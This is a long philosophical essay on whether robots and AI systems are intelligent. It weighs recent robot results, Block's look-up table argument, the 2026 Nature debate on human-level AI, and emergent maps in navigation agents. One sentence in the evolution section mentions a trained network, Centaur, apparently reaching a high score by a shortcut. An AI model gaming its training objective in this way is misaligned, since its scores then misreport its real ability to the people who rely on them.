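At the start of 2026, Rivière and Denain found that robots that handle objects were in commercial use mainly for simple tasks in controlled settings. The roboticists they interviewed said warehouse picking was over 99% reliable. Robots were much less reliable at harder jobs. Physical Intelligence's robots averaged about 52% across a set of very difficult tasks, such as turning a key in a lock, even after extra training on each. Most demonstrations did not test whether a skill would carry over to new objects or places, but Physical Intelligence had shown its robots folding laundry and tidying in unfamiliar homes.

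π0.7 went further a few months later. Ai and colleagues tested it in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data, with sequences of three to six instructions for tidying, wiping up spills and using the furniture. It followed far more of them than the company's earlier models. On familiar tasks it often succeeded more than 90% of the time, and on unfamiliar tasks, or familiar tasks with an unfamiliar robot body, 60–80% of the time. On the shirt-folding test with the larger robot it succeeded in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators who were also folding shirts with that robot for the first time managed 80.6%.

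The robot could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer just by being told to. The task takes several minutes and has many stages, and a person had to talk the robot through them ("open the air fryer", "pick up the sweet potato"). Ai and colleagues then used those spoken steps to train a model that gave the instructions itself, and the robot did about as well without the person. They also acknowledge that it is hard to say which tasks are new to the robot, because there is so much training data that something close to a supposedly unseen task may be in it under another label.

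Koetsier (2026), in *Figure's Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, reports a larger test by the humanoid robot company Figure, whose robot attempted household chores in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had never trained. It succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for a version trained without one large dataset. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *Figure新模型来了*, describes videos of the new model, Helix 2.5, in which the robot failed to grasp an object on the floor and tried again from another angle. It also folded four towels almost without error, but took more than five minutes.

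Google DeepMind introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as the company's first model to control an entire humanoid, which could walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin on a low shelf. Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that the humanoid picked things up from a shelf 76.3% of the time, from a table 68.4% and from the floor 45.7%. Engadget's *Google's new Gemini Robotics 2 platform allows for 'intelligent whole-body control'* notes that the model was trained specifically for every task in the launch video. Google has since released another robotics model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, which appears in the references of *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November.

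The electronics company Xiaomi (2026) trained the same kind of model differently, first on 100,000 hours of recorded hand movements that involved no robot, then on a smaller amount of robot data, including 7,200 hours from real homes. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) reports average success rates in simulated household tests of 74.5% on one benchmark and 57.4% on a broader one.

Floridi attributes engineering's success to people adapting the surroundings to suit the machines. In early 2026 this explanation still fitted most robots that handled objects commercially. But nobody had rearranged the 30 homes for Figure's robot or the six rooms for π0.7, and a 56% success rate in an unfamiliar house is far too high to be explained by a convenient layout. Even so, most people would not trust a robot with that success rate to handle dishes unsupervised. If intelligence means acting appropriately in an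 uncertain environment, as Albus defines it, the newest robots have some and the scripted welding arm has almost none.

### Brooks on hands

Brooks doubts that this approach will produce skilful hands. His September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, argues that humanoid companies are collecting the wrong data by filming people doing chores and expecting networks to learn the skill from the video. Human dexterity depends on touch, and video doesn't capture the signals from the hand's roughly 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks cited experiments by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, despite seeing the matches clearly. He added that speech and image recognition succeeded partly because engineers already knew how to capture and prepare sound and pictures, but that they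 have no comparable tradition for touch.

Figure's result is the most direct later evidence about video. Videos that people filmed of themselves at home raised the robot's success rate, while the robot, the architecture and the task-specific data stayed the same. So video of people can teach a robot a good deal about chores. But tidying a room, making a bed and slowly folding a towel do not demand much of the fingers, and the robot also had task-specific data. An earlier Figure experiment used human video alone. According to Figure's *Project Go-Big*, the robot learned from it how to steer itself while walking, which Brooks had not said was impossible.

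The results for fingers are closer to what he predicted. With a five-fingered hand, Gemini Robotics 2 succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts to seal a ziplock bag. With a two-fingered gripper, the same model scored 89.6% on precise insertion. eesel AI's *Gemini Robotics 2* contrasts these results and quotes DeepMind's admission that multi-finger manipulation "remains challenging". Because the tasks differ, the figures do not directly compare the hand with the gripper. The failures also cannot be attributed to video alone, because Google also trained the model with remote operators and simulations.

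π0.7 is awkward for Brooks in another way. It makes espresso, peels vegetables and folds laundry with two-fingered grippers, using only cameras and joint positions. Evidently a robot can do some fairly delicate jobs without a sense of touch. Figure, meanwhile, has put sensors in its robot's fingertips that detect forces as small as the weight of three grams, as The Decoder's *figure ai shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* reports, and the robot can take a single pill out of a box. That is roughly the direction in which Brooks wanted the field to go. His forecast about humanlike hands has held up so far, but anyone who took him to mean that video is useless would have been wrong within a year.

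### Robots built to test theories

Some roboticists try to model cognition. Their field is called cognitive robotics, or developmental robotics when it deals with how abilities grow. *Learning Body Models* (Hoffmann, 2021) describes the method as understanding by building. Researchers take a theory of how a person or animal does something, build it into a robot, and compare the robot with the person or animal. In the strictest version, the robot must reproduce behaviour from particular psychological experiments, learn it in a similar way, and have an architecture that fits what neuroscientists know about the brain. Hoffmann stresses that researchers compare the inner workings as well as the behaviour, which is close to Pylyshyn's demand for strong equivalence.

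The iCub, a humanoid robot from the Italian Institute of Technology, has the proportions of a four-year-old child, with two eyes, hearing, a sense of balance and skin that responds to touch. Hoffmann's group uses humanoids like it to study how infants learn about their own bodies. Fetuses touch their faces, and from about 19 weeks they open their mouths before the hand arrives. Hoffmann hypothesizes that babies learn where their body parts are from how movement, posture and touch go together when they touch themselves. A robot with skin can touch itself too. If it can't learn to reach for a spot on its arm from those signals, the theory is incomplete.

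Researchers can also run experiments on such models that nobody could run on a child. At the University of Tokyo, Yasuo Kuniyoshi's laboratory built a simulated fetus and compared its development inside and outside the womb. Other robots test theories about animals. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe one from 1992 with an eye modelled on a housefly's, in which the facets are packed more densely at the front than at the sides. Nearby objects seem to move faster at the side of a moving animal than in front. The uneven spacing compensates for this, so the same simple motion detectors work all over the eye. Brooks took up this kind of work himself in the 1990s with Cog, a humanoid torso that his group used partly to explore theories of human development.

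These robots are all exceptions to premise 2. They also show that one half of the premise can be true without the other, because a builder may model cognition and also want performance. Hoffmann hopes that robots that learn their own bodies the way infants do will be able to recalibrate themselves after damage, and that knowledge of how people represent the space around them will make robots safer to work beside.

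### Fast and slow systems

Commercial robots sometimes have labels that suggest a similar ambition. Figure divides its software into System 1 and System 2, names that Daniel Kahneman made famous in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Kahneman used System 1 to mean quick, automatic thinking, such as hearing anger in a voice, and System 2 to mean slow, effortful thinking, such as working out 17 × 24. In Figure's robot, according to The Decoder, System 2 handles language and planning, while System 1 connects the sensors to the joints and runs 200 times a second.

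Splitting the work between two networks of different speeds makes engineering sense. A large network that understands instructions takes too long to compute each answer, and a robot that waited for it between movements would drop things. The Figure team could have arrived at this design without drawing on psychology.

A model of Kahneman's theory would have to predict the mistakes people make and when they make them. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, many people quickly answer that the ball costs ten cents, when it costs five. In the theory, a fast process produces this error and a slow one fails to check it. Figure's *Helix* instead lists the original design's advantages as speed, handling of new objects, ease of scaling up and a simple architecture. The later version added a "System 0", a whole-body controller with no counterpart in Kahneman's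 theory. System 0 learned from human data, but the resemblance to people is in how the body moves, which Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* credits to this controller.

In *HomeBody*, Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026) treated the middle layer as optional. They replaced the learned System 1 with a library of ready-made skills, such as walking to a place or opening a drawer, and let OpenAI's GPT Astra call on them directly. A humanoid then cleared up a kitchen it had never seen. That was a sufficient test of the design, whereas a psychologist who removed System 1 from a theory of human thought would have to show that the theory still fitted people. The labels in these robots are therefore mostly just names. Floridi and Nobre's complaint about words borrowed from psychology is fair here, although a borrowed name isn't evidence either way about how the machine works.

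### How far premises 1 and 2 are true

Premise 1 holds for nearly every robot for sale or hire, and for the most capable ones in laboratories. Their builders adjust an equation, a layer of behaviour, a reward or the training data, and keep what scores well. Experiments with robots like the iCub are different because they try to model how children develop, so a design that outperforms a child may be a worse model.

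Premise 2 is true of the same large group, but not of all robots, so the method argument can't establish its conclusion for those built to test theories of cognition. This limit matters little to the argument's defenders, who mostly have Roombas, warehouse arms and humanoids in mind.

A harder case is a part that engineers added to improve performance but that also resembles something from a theory of cognition. Hoffmann and Pfeifer report that some theorists regard internal simulation, the ability to predict what one would sense after an action, as the hallmark of cognition. π0.7 uses generated pictures of the near future. The match is partial because the pictures show a desired result, not the consequence of a particular movement. Ai and colleagues included the pictures because they helped. They were critical to the robot's success when it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge,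 the reverse of what its training data showed.

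## Whether the inner process decides if behaviour is intelligent

Premise 3 of the method argument is that whether a system is intelligent depends on the process inside it and not only on its behaviour. The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known case for judging by behaviour alone. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a question about how well they do in a game. In what is now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages for a fixed time, such as an hour, with a machine in one room and a person in another. The machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

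Turing realised that a machine might fail his test because it thinks very differently from a person. He answered that this need not trouble anyone if some machine does pass. As Block reads him, Turing treated passing as enough for intelligence, without claiming that every intelligent thing would pass.

### What a pass is worth

Machines can now pass the Turing test. Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego writes that researchers there found in March 2025 that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they took the actual humans for human. The result is impressive, but GPT-4.5 can't be more human than a human, so the judges must have relied on signs of humanity that the model gave more often than the people did.

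Block had raised this kind of worry in 1981, using the example of ELIZA. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote this program in the 1960s to imitate a psychiatrist, in about two hundred lines of code. ELIZA looks for keywords in what the user types and gives a stock reply to the highest-ranked one. "Father" ranks above "everybody", so if a user types that his father is afraid of everybody, the program asks what else comes to mind when he thinks of his father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. GPT-4.5 is far more capable than ELIZA, but both results depend partly on how suspicious the judges are and how much they know about machines. Judges can also make the opposite mistake and reject an intelligent machine because its style seems mechanical.

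Block therefore improved the behavioural definition of intelligence before attacking it. He defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any series of remarks, whether or not a judge is there to assess the responses. The word "capacity" covers intelligent people who are paralysed or prefer to play dumb, since they would respond sensibly if their bodies or wishes were different. The definition also avoids a standard objection to behavioural accounts of pain, that a good actor can behave as if in pain without feeling any. It is hard to imagine anyone pretending perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, but Block described a machine that could respond sensibly to any series of remarks and still lack intelligence.

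### The machine with a list

The number of series of sentences that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite, because English has a limited number of words and people type at a limited speed. In Block's thought experiment, a large team of clever programmers goes through all of them and keeps each one that reads as a conversation in which the second speaker always answers sensibly. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might decide to reply as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

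Suppose a judge types "Do you like the sea?" The machine finds all the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "Only from the beach". The judge types "Can't you swim?" The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues this way for the full hour. The list has a sensible answer to whatever the judge types, so the machine meets the behavioural definition of intelligence. But it only matches strings of letters. Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", a comparison that Floridi applied to robot companions thirty years later.

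Nobody could build the machine, because the list is too long. A conversation of 1,000 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could run in up to

10,000^1,000 = 10^4,000

ways, which is a one followed by four thousand zeros. Most of these are gibberish, so the list itself would be shorter. Block considered a lower figure, which he admitted was partly arbitrary. If 10^15 sentences of twenty words make sense, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are (10^15)^100 = 10^1,500 possible conversations. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. He also described a version that stores a single reply to each thing the judge might say, with the conversations branching like a tree. If the judge makes 50 of the 100 remarks, that cuts the number to about 10^750, which is no more practical.

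Block wanted his argument to cover intelligence in general and not only conversation, so he extended the machine to a robot. Light and pressure vary continuously, but a list can cover only a finite number of possible inputs. He therefore asked readers to imagine Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for having such eyes. Yet they could see only a finite number of picture sequences in a minute. For example, a grid of 100 by 100 dots has 2^10,000 possible patterns, or about 10^3,010. At ten pictures a second, there are roughly 10^1,800,000 possible sequences in a minute.

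If programmers could write down a sensible movement for every such series, they could make an unintelligent robot that acted as intelligently as a person in every situation. Block also thought that separate steps, if small enough, could replace the continuous signals in human senses without affecting the brain or behaviour. Today's robots don't require this assumption, because their digital cameras and joint sensors already deliver a limited range of numbers.

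### Objections to the machine

Block argued that the machine counts against the behavioural view even though it could never exist, because the view is a claim about what intelligence is, and one possible counterexample is enough to refute it. He added that any law of nature that forbids the machine is presumably a law of physics about how much information fits into a given space, not a law about thinking.

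This reply succeeds against someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but it is much weaker against someone who treats behaviour as evidence of intelligence. The impossible size of the list is a reason to trust behaviour in practice. If a machine fits inside a robot and still responds sensibly to an endless variety of things that nobody foresaw, it can't be looking up a prepared answer to each, as Block's machine does, so it must be producing its responses in some other way. Whether that other way amounts to thought is still open.

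Another response is to revise the behavioural definition. Newell and Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid searches that grow exponentially, and Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that sensible responses should count as intelligence only if the system avoids such a search. That condition would exclude the machine with the list. Block pointed out that it concerns the system's internal processing, so anyone who adopts it has accepted psychologism. This seems right, and it means that the more natural ways of saving the behavioural view require giving up the claim that behaviour alone determines intelligence.

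A critic may also suspect Block of simply changing the meaning of "intelligent", since we normally judge intelligence by what people say and do. Block answered with the example of a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with the black pieces in one game and the white pieces in the other. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and keeps relaying moves until the games end. (The philosopher Georges Rey told Block that this had really happened.) Anyone watching would take the man for a genius, but would change their mind on learning how he did it. Ordinary speakers therefore already accept that performance can mislead, and that the way to tell whether it shows intelligence is to ask how the person produced it.

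Block held that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence, because it could produce things its makers never thought of. Its intelligence would belong to it just as a child's intelligence belongs to the child and not to the parents. He therefore rejected the broader conclusion, which the chess example might suggest, that every machine merely relays its programmers' intelligence. If his own machine makes a clever pun, however, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it on the list. On this account, robots that learn have a better claim to intelligence than robots that follow scripts. When π0.7 folded shirts on the larger robot, it approached the cloth differently from the people who had demonstrated folding on the smaller one, so none of them can take credit for that movement as the programmer can for the pun.

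In a footnote, Block added that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing is so elementary. Premise 4 of the method argument, by contrast, rules out a process because of what the builders did or did not copy. Psychologism concerns what happens inside the machine when it responds, so two machines with the same processing would get the same verdict whatever their history.

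### Martians who think differently

Philosophers sometimes reject psychologism because they think it is prejudiced in favour of human beings. Block told another story about Martians to show that it isn't. In it, they behave as intelligently as we do. We learn each other's languages, and we trade with them, publish in their journals and enjoy their films. Then human and Martian psychologists compare notes and find that the two species think in very different ways.

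Block described the difference as a series of engineering choices. A machine built to draw conclusions from English sentences could apply its rules of inference directly to the English, or it could first translate each sentence into an artificial language that makes the logical structure plain. Translating takes extra work but allows simpler rules. If humans and Martians differed in dozens of ways like this, Block argued, it would be "crude human chauvinism" to say the Martians were not intelligent.

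The two stories are consistent because psychologism rules out some processes without requiring any particular one. Block's machine shows that at least one kind of process does not produce intelligence, however good the behaviour is, while the Martians show that a process quite unlike ours can. So intelligence does not require strong equivalence with a human being, meaning the same steps built from the same basic operations.

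Premise 3 is therefore true, but in a weaker form than defenders of the method argument would like. A system does need a process of the right kind, but "right" means only that the process isn't one of those that fail. Block's argument doesn't show that the processes of engineered robots in general fail. He wrote that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of information processing, perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and he wished that he could say more. His account is enough to rule out a list of prepared answers, but not to settle whether a neural network that has learned to unload a dishwasher is intelligent.

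If Block is right about his last example, a machine can contain an accurate model of a mind without having one, which is uncomfortable for people who hope to create intelligence by copying the mind. He imagined a robot with a complete description of one person's psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, its computer works out from the description that the person would say "Heraclitus", and the robot makes that sound. Block doubted that the robot would be thinking, though he admitted that he had not fully argued the point. In his view, some machines that manipulate symbols are intelligent, but this one isn't because the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among ours. The example is less convincing than the list, since a computer that works through every step of someone's reasoning is doing something rather elaborate.

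### A standard with seven features

Richardson and colleagues set a much more demanding standard. They argue that intelligence is the activity of attempting, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They also say that language models learn mostly from these traces, because people publish their papers and code without the failed attempts behind them.

Richardson and colleagues divide the activity into seven features and apply them to nine kinds of AI system: models prompted to write out their steps, reasoning models, groups of models that debate, lead agents with subagents, coding agents, agents that do research or operate computers, agents with stored memories, self-improving agents, and "AI scientists" that automate research. A system *carries out* a feature if it does what the feature requires, and *only displays* it if its output merely looks as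 if it does. The table gives the number of kinds in each category.

| Feature | What it requires | Carry it out | Only display it | Lack it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Making attempts and revising those that fail | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Extension over time | Returning to a problem and reworking earlier attempts | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Engagement with uncertainty | Recognising a badly posed problem and tolerating not knowing | 0 | 9 | 0 |
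| Feedback from the material | Changing course when a proof, canvas or program resists | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Framing | Judging which problems and moves are worth pursuing | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Accountability to others | Answering people who challenge the reasoning or the question | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Formation | Becoming a different kind of thinker through practice | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Reasoning models earn the mark for trial and revision only on tasks hard enough to need the intermediate steps. On easier tasks, their written reasoning may have little to do with how they reached the answer. An agent that reads its notes from yesterday merely displays extension over time, because the work continues through the notes rather than through the agent. AI scientist systems merely display framing, because they rank hypotheses by fixed criteria to pursue a goal that a person gave them.

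None of the nine is a robot, but some of the features apply easily to robots. When a cup slips out of a gripper, it changes the robot's next pictures and therefore its next movements, which is a clear case of feedback from the material. A robot whose network stays fixed while it works would not carry out formation.

The chosen features suit scientists, painters and mathematicians, who work on one problem for months, better than they suit most everyday thinking. A woman who sees that it is raining and takes an umbrella has had a thought, though she made no failed attempts and nobody challenged her framing. Someone with amnesia who cannot remember yesterday's work can still think about today's. Richardson and colleagues may have found some of what makes people good at difficult work, but Block asks whether there is any thought at all.

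The standard also seems stricter for machines than for animals. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial, resistance and revision in honeybee swarms and even slime moulds. Their biological example of framing is that selection pressures define what counts as a good nest site, but the bees did not choose those pressures, any more than a coding agent chooses its task. Their biological example of extension over time includes the trails that animals build up. A trail is a record outside the animal, much like an agent's file of notes, yet Richardson and colleagues do not count the notes in the agent's favour. They could reply that the biological examples only illustrate the different forms each feature can take, but then it is unclear why a machine's notes should not be another form.

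The coding also rests on Richardson and colleagues' reading of earlier studies, not on a new experiment. They propose tests that would give people and machines the same tasks. In one, the solver gets a problem without enough information for a single answer, and the testers record whether it notices. In another, the solver returns to a problem after the testers have removed its stored record of the first session. Results from such tests would be better evidence than the present table. Richardson and colleagues left out experimental agents that update their own networks from experience because nobody had run the test needed to code them.

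Even if the seven features are the right ones, they give the method argument little support. Richardson and colleagues do not require a machine to run the same algorithm as a brain, which they call neither attainable nor desirable. They also sketch systems that engineers could build to supply missing features, such as an agent that must reconsider how it has framed a problem when another agent's objection holds. Their standard tests a machine's process but lets its builders produce that process by any method.

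### The 2026 dispute in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) renewed the case for judging intelligence by behaviour in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary published in Nature in February 2026. The group, two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist, concluded that it does. They were writing about large language models, not robots, but some robots now use such models to plan, and the same conclusion could apply to a robot that performed as well.

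Chen and colleagues argued that we judge whether other people are intelligent without looking inside their heads. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they wrote that "we infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving" and that the same applies to machines. No single test settles the matter, but evidence accumulates. Johnson describes three levels of evidence in the commentary. The lowest, which includes the Turing test, is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem-solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which hardly any human achieves. Chen and colleagues judged that the best models had already reached the first two levels.

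They also denied that intelligence needs a body. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and people would call an alien intelligent even if they knew it only by radio. Some readers on Daily Nous objected that Hawking did have a body and had grown up acting in the world. This is a fair objection to the example, but it is less clear that it helps sceptics about robots, because robots also have bodies and act in the world.

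The 73% figure is the weakest evidence for the commentary's conclusion, since it depends on what the judges believed. The olympiad results are stronger evidence, because markers check whether a proof is correct, not whether its author seems human. Solving many new problems in different fields is real evidence that a machine can reason, unless we can explain its success in some other way. Most of the replies claimed that we can explain it without reasoning.

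On Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin raised the example of the look-up table, which Block had used 45 years earlier. The example would refute Chen and colleagues if they had defined intelligence as performance, but it doesn't refute them to the extent that they treat performance as evidence. They begin with an informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. But they also say, in a sentence quoted on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, that they are drawing on clear cases "rather than stipulating a definition".

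Maudlin's other argument is better. In a supermarket we can tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree. If we learned that many people had been working hard to make things that look like apples, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, engineers built language models to produce the kind of text that people produce, so human-sounding text from a model is weaker evidence of thought than the same text from a person. It is not biased to take this into account, but this is only a reason to look more carefully. Maudlin went further and said that language models prove that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs need not be larger than the universe. They prove this only if we already know that they are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

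In *AI and the human mind*, a letter of reply in Nature, Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat minds and language models as two black boxes and judge both by their outputs, although only the mind is a black box. He argues that we do not yet fully understand how the mind produces behaviour and can explain that behaviour only by intelligence. We do know how language models work, because people designed them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Vannacci thinks this mechanism is enough to explain their behaviour without appealing to understanding. He does not rule out machine intelligence, but he would accept it only if a machine did something that its known mechanism could not fully explain.

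This test is too strict. If neuroscientists one day explained everything a person says by the workings of the brain, Vannacci's reasoning would imply that humans are not intelligent either. Explaining how a thing works does not generally rule out a description of what it is doing. A binary circuit that takes 148 from 305 is subtracting, even though engineers can explain every step.

We know what language models' designers trained them to do and what calculations the models perform, but not much about what those calculations achieve together, so it is also misleading to say that we know how the models work. Leon Bergen, one of the commentary's four authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Researchers have begun to find out by intervening inside the networks. A contributor to Leiter Reports cites studies that identified circuits for continuing a pattern that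 has just appeared, and others suggesting that models plan before they write. Cameron Buckner gives a simpler example on Daily Nous. When the developers of the Go program AlphaGo switched off its search through future moves, it still played at the level of a skilled human, using only its trained estimates of which moves were good. Experiments like this provide the kind of evidence about inner processes that psychologism requires, and their results can count for or against a system's intelligence.

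Vannacci is right that we know more about the origins of language models than Chen and colleagues take into account in their comparison. But as with Maudlin's apples, we should examine the process itself, because knowing that engineers designed it does not tell us what we will find.

Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing statistical approximation with intelligence, while granting that models have solved some open problems in mathematics. A second letter in Nature was titled *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). "Statistical approximation" describes how a network got its settings, which does not by itself determine what the network can do or whether it thinks. Marcus has a stronger point when he says that the commentary redefines "artificial general intelligence", a term many people use for something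 more ambitious than passing exams. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that the commentary slips from general intelligence to that term. This objection affects whether the industry has reached its declared goal, but not whether a machine has any thoughts at all.

The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the commentary's whole approach. He argues that its definition is circular, because it explains intelligence by "cognitive" tasks, and a cognitive task is usually one that requires intelligence. He also argues that the definition is too broad. A miner who defined gold as a yellowish metal could "prove" that his pyrite was gold, and in the same way a definition based on performance cannot separate intelligence from a good imitation. Feser proposes that intelligence is the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions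 and reason logically from one proposition to another. His objection about breadth is correct and essentially the same as Block's. It shows that Chen and colleagues need more than performance to be certain of their conclusion, but it does not show that the conclusion is false.

Feser claims to know that AI systems can only simulate intelligence, and he compares them with stage magic. However good the magicians Penn and Teller become, they will only ever simulate magic, because they use sleight of hand and other ordinary means. AI systems, he argues, respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to what the symbols mean. He regards this limit as a conceptual point about their methods, not a hypothesis that evidence might overturn.

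Comparing a robot's intelligence to sleight of hand assumes the point in dispute, that intelligence can't be produced by ordinary means. Sleight of hand can't be real magic because real magic, if it existed, would by definition not work by ordinary means. Nobody has shown that this is true of intelligence. If a forger trying to make imitation diamonds arranged carbon atoms in the structure of diamond, he would have made real diamonds.

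Feser also points out that AI programs often make mistakes that reveal a lack of understanding. But he says further training could only make the simulation more convincing, so he would not accept better performance as evidence of understanding. If so, it is hard to see why poor performance should be evidence against it.

A nerve cell responds to the chemicals and voltages that reach it, not to what they mean. If responding only to physical properties ruled out intelligence, as the claim about symbols implies, it would seem to rule out brains as well as computers. To exclude robots but not people, Feser has to add that human thought is not the work of the brain alone, a view he defends in his book *Immortal Souls*.

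## Whether cognition has to be modelled in order to be built

Premise 4 of the method argument is that a process not modelled on cognition is not the right kind to make a machine intelligent. The most familiar reply is that aeroplanes fly without copying birds. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* that attempts at flight succeeded once the Wright brothers and others stopped imitating birds and studied aerodynamics.

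The Wright brothers' aircraft was partly modelled on birds. Wilbur Wright watched buzzards, noticed that they regained their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and controlled his aircraft in the same way. But a bird's flapping wings both hold it up and drive it forward, whereas the Wrights used fixed wings for lift and propellers for thrust. They chose the shape of the wings by testing about 200 small models in a wind tunnel.

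### Where the aeroplane analogy helps and where it fails

The analogy refutes the general principle that a machine can do what an animal does only if its makers copied the animal's method. Anyone who accepts premise 4 therefore needs a reason to think that cognition is an exception.

Whether something flies depends almost entirely on the result, so a machine that takes off, crosses the Channel and lands where its pilot wants has flown. But intelligence in Block's sense also depends on the process inside the machine.

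The contrast is not complete, though, because whether something is flying also depends on the process. An aeroplane hanging from a crane could trace the same path as one in flight, but it would not be flying, because the air would not be holding it up. This condition still allows feathers, fixed wings, rotors and hot-air balloons. If Block is right that some processes fail to produce intelligence but many different ones could succeed, then intelligence is rather like flight, and his Martians are like the aeroplanes.

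The analogy shares a more serious weakness with the comparison with diamonds. Engineers know what holds a wing up, but nobody has a comparable theory of what makes a process count as thought. The analogy shows that premise 4 needs an argument, but it can't show that it is false.

### The argument from evolution

Evolution is an actual counterexample to premise 4. Animals whose nervous systems led them to food and away from predators left more descendants than their rivals. Natural selection acted on what the animals did, and at first there were no minds to copy, yet it produced brains that perceive, remember and reason. So at least one kind of process is cognition even though nobody modelled it on cognition, and the premise as stated is false.

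The philosopher David Chalmers argued in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) that if evolution could produce human-level intelligence without foresight, people should in principle be able to produce it much faster by using their intelligence.

A defender of the method argument can restrict premise 4 to artefacts, but must then explain why engineers have to model cognition when natural selection did not. Some philosophers would say that evolution matters because it makes living things. A defender could also argue that training a network is too different from natural selection for an argument about one to apply to the other.

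Natural selection favours animals that survive and reproduce, and training favours settings that score well. Neither requires the inner process to take any particular form, which is the similarity that matters most to premise 4. To find improvements, selection relies on random variation, while a training program usually calculates which way to adjust each parameter. This makes training faster, but it is hard to see why it should make the product less intelligent.

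Other differences are more important. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, while the brain has something like a hundred trillion connections. The genes cannot list the strength of each connection, so evolution had to produce brains that learn. Training sets an artificial network's parameters directly, so the network can store a great deal that an animal has to work out. Block's machine was unintelligent because it relied entirely on stored answers.

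Survival also required many abilities at once, in surroundings that kept changing. Training rewards a network for raising a single score, which the network may do by a shortcut, as Centaur apparently did. Robots such as π0.7 also learn mostly by imitating people, who already think, whereas evolution worked without examples. Imitation could help a network acquire something like thought, or let it reproduce the results of thinking without doing any.

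The argument from evolution therefore shows that nobody has to model cognition to produce it, but not that rewarding performance always produces it. Natural selection also produced oak trees, which have no nervous system. Pressure to perform presumably leads to cognition only when the task needs it and no simpler solution is available. Researchers can test this on trained networks by looking inside them.

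### Maps in the memories of blind agents

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, tested whether a network would form a map if it was rewarded only for reaching a destination. Their agent was a simulated cylinder 1.5 metres tall that moved through three-dimensional scans of real buildings. It could step forward 25 centimetres, turn ten degrees or stop. It had no sight, hearing or touch. At each step it received only the location of the goal and its own position and heading, both measured from where it started. Its memory was general-purpose, with no part set aside for a map.

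In buildings new to it, the agent reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Its routes scored 62.9% for efficiency, where 100% would mean always succeeding by the shortest route. A simple hand-written rule, to head for the goal and follow any wall in the way, scored only 46% for efficiency, even when the researchers specified whether to turn left or right at each wall. Without memory the agent almost never succeeded, and its performance improved with longer memory, up to about a thousand steps.

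To find out what the memory held, Wijmans and colleagues adapted an old experiment on chimpanzees. In the original, a person carried a chimpanzee around and showed it where food was hidden. Once free, the animal took shortcuts to the food instead of retracing the person's route. In the new version, the researchers copied one agent's memory at the end of a journey into a second agent, which then made the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0% for efficiency because it cut out the detours.

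The comparison with 62.9% overstates what the memory contributed, because second agents that started with an empty memory scored only about 13 points lower than those with a transplant. But 13 points is a large gain, and the transplanted memory was just as useful for making the journey in reverse, where a record of turns would help much less.

The researchers also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. Its drawings overlapped with the true plan by 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained agent. These maps are rough, and the network also relied on what it had learned about how buildings are usually laid out. The result for collisions was clearer. The agent had no collision sensor, but just ten of its memory's 3,072 units were enough to detect with 96% accuracy whether it had just bumped into something.

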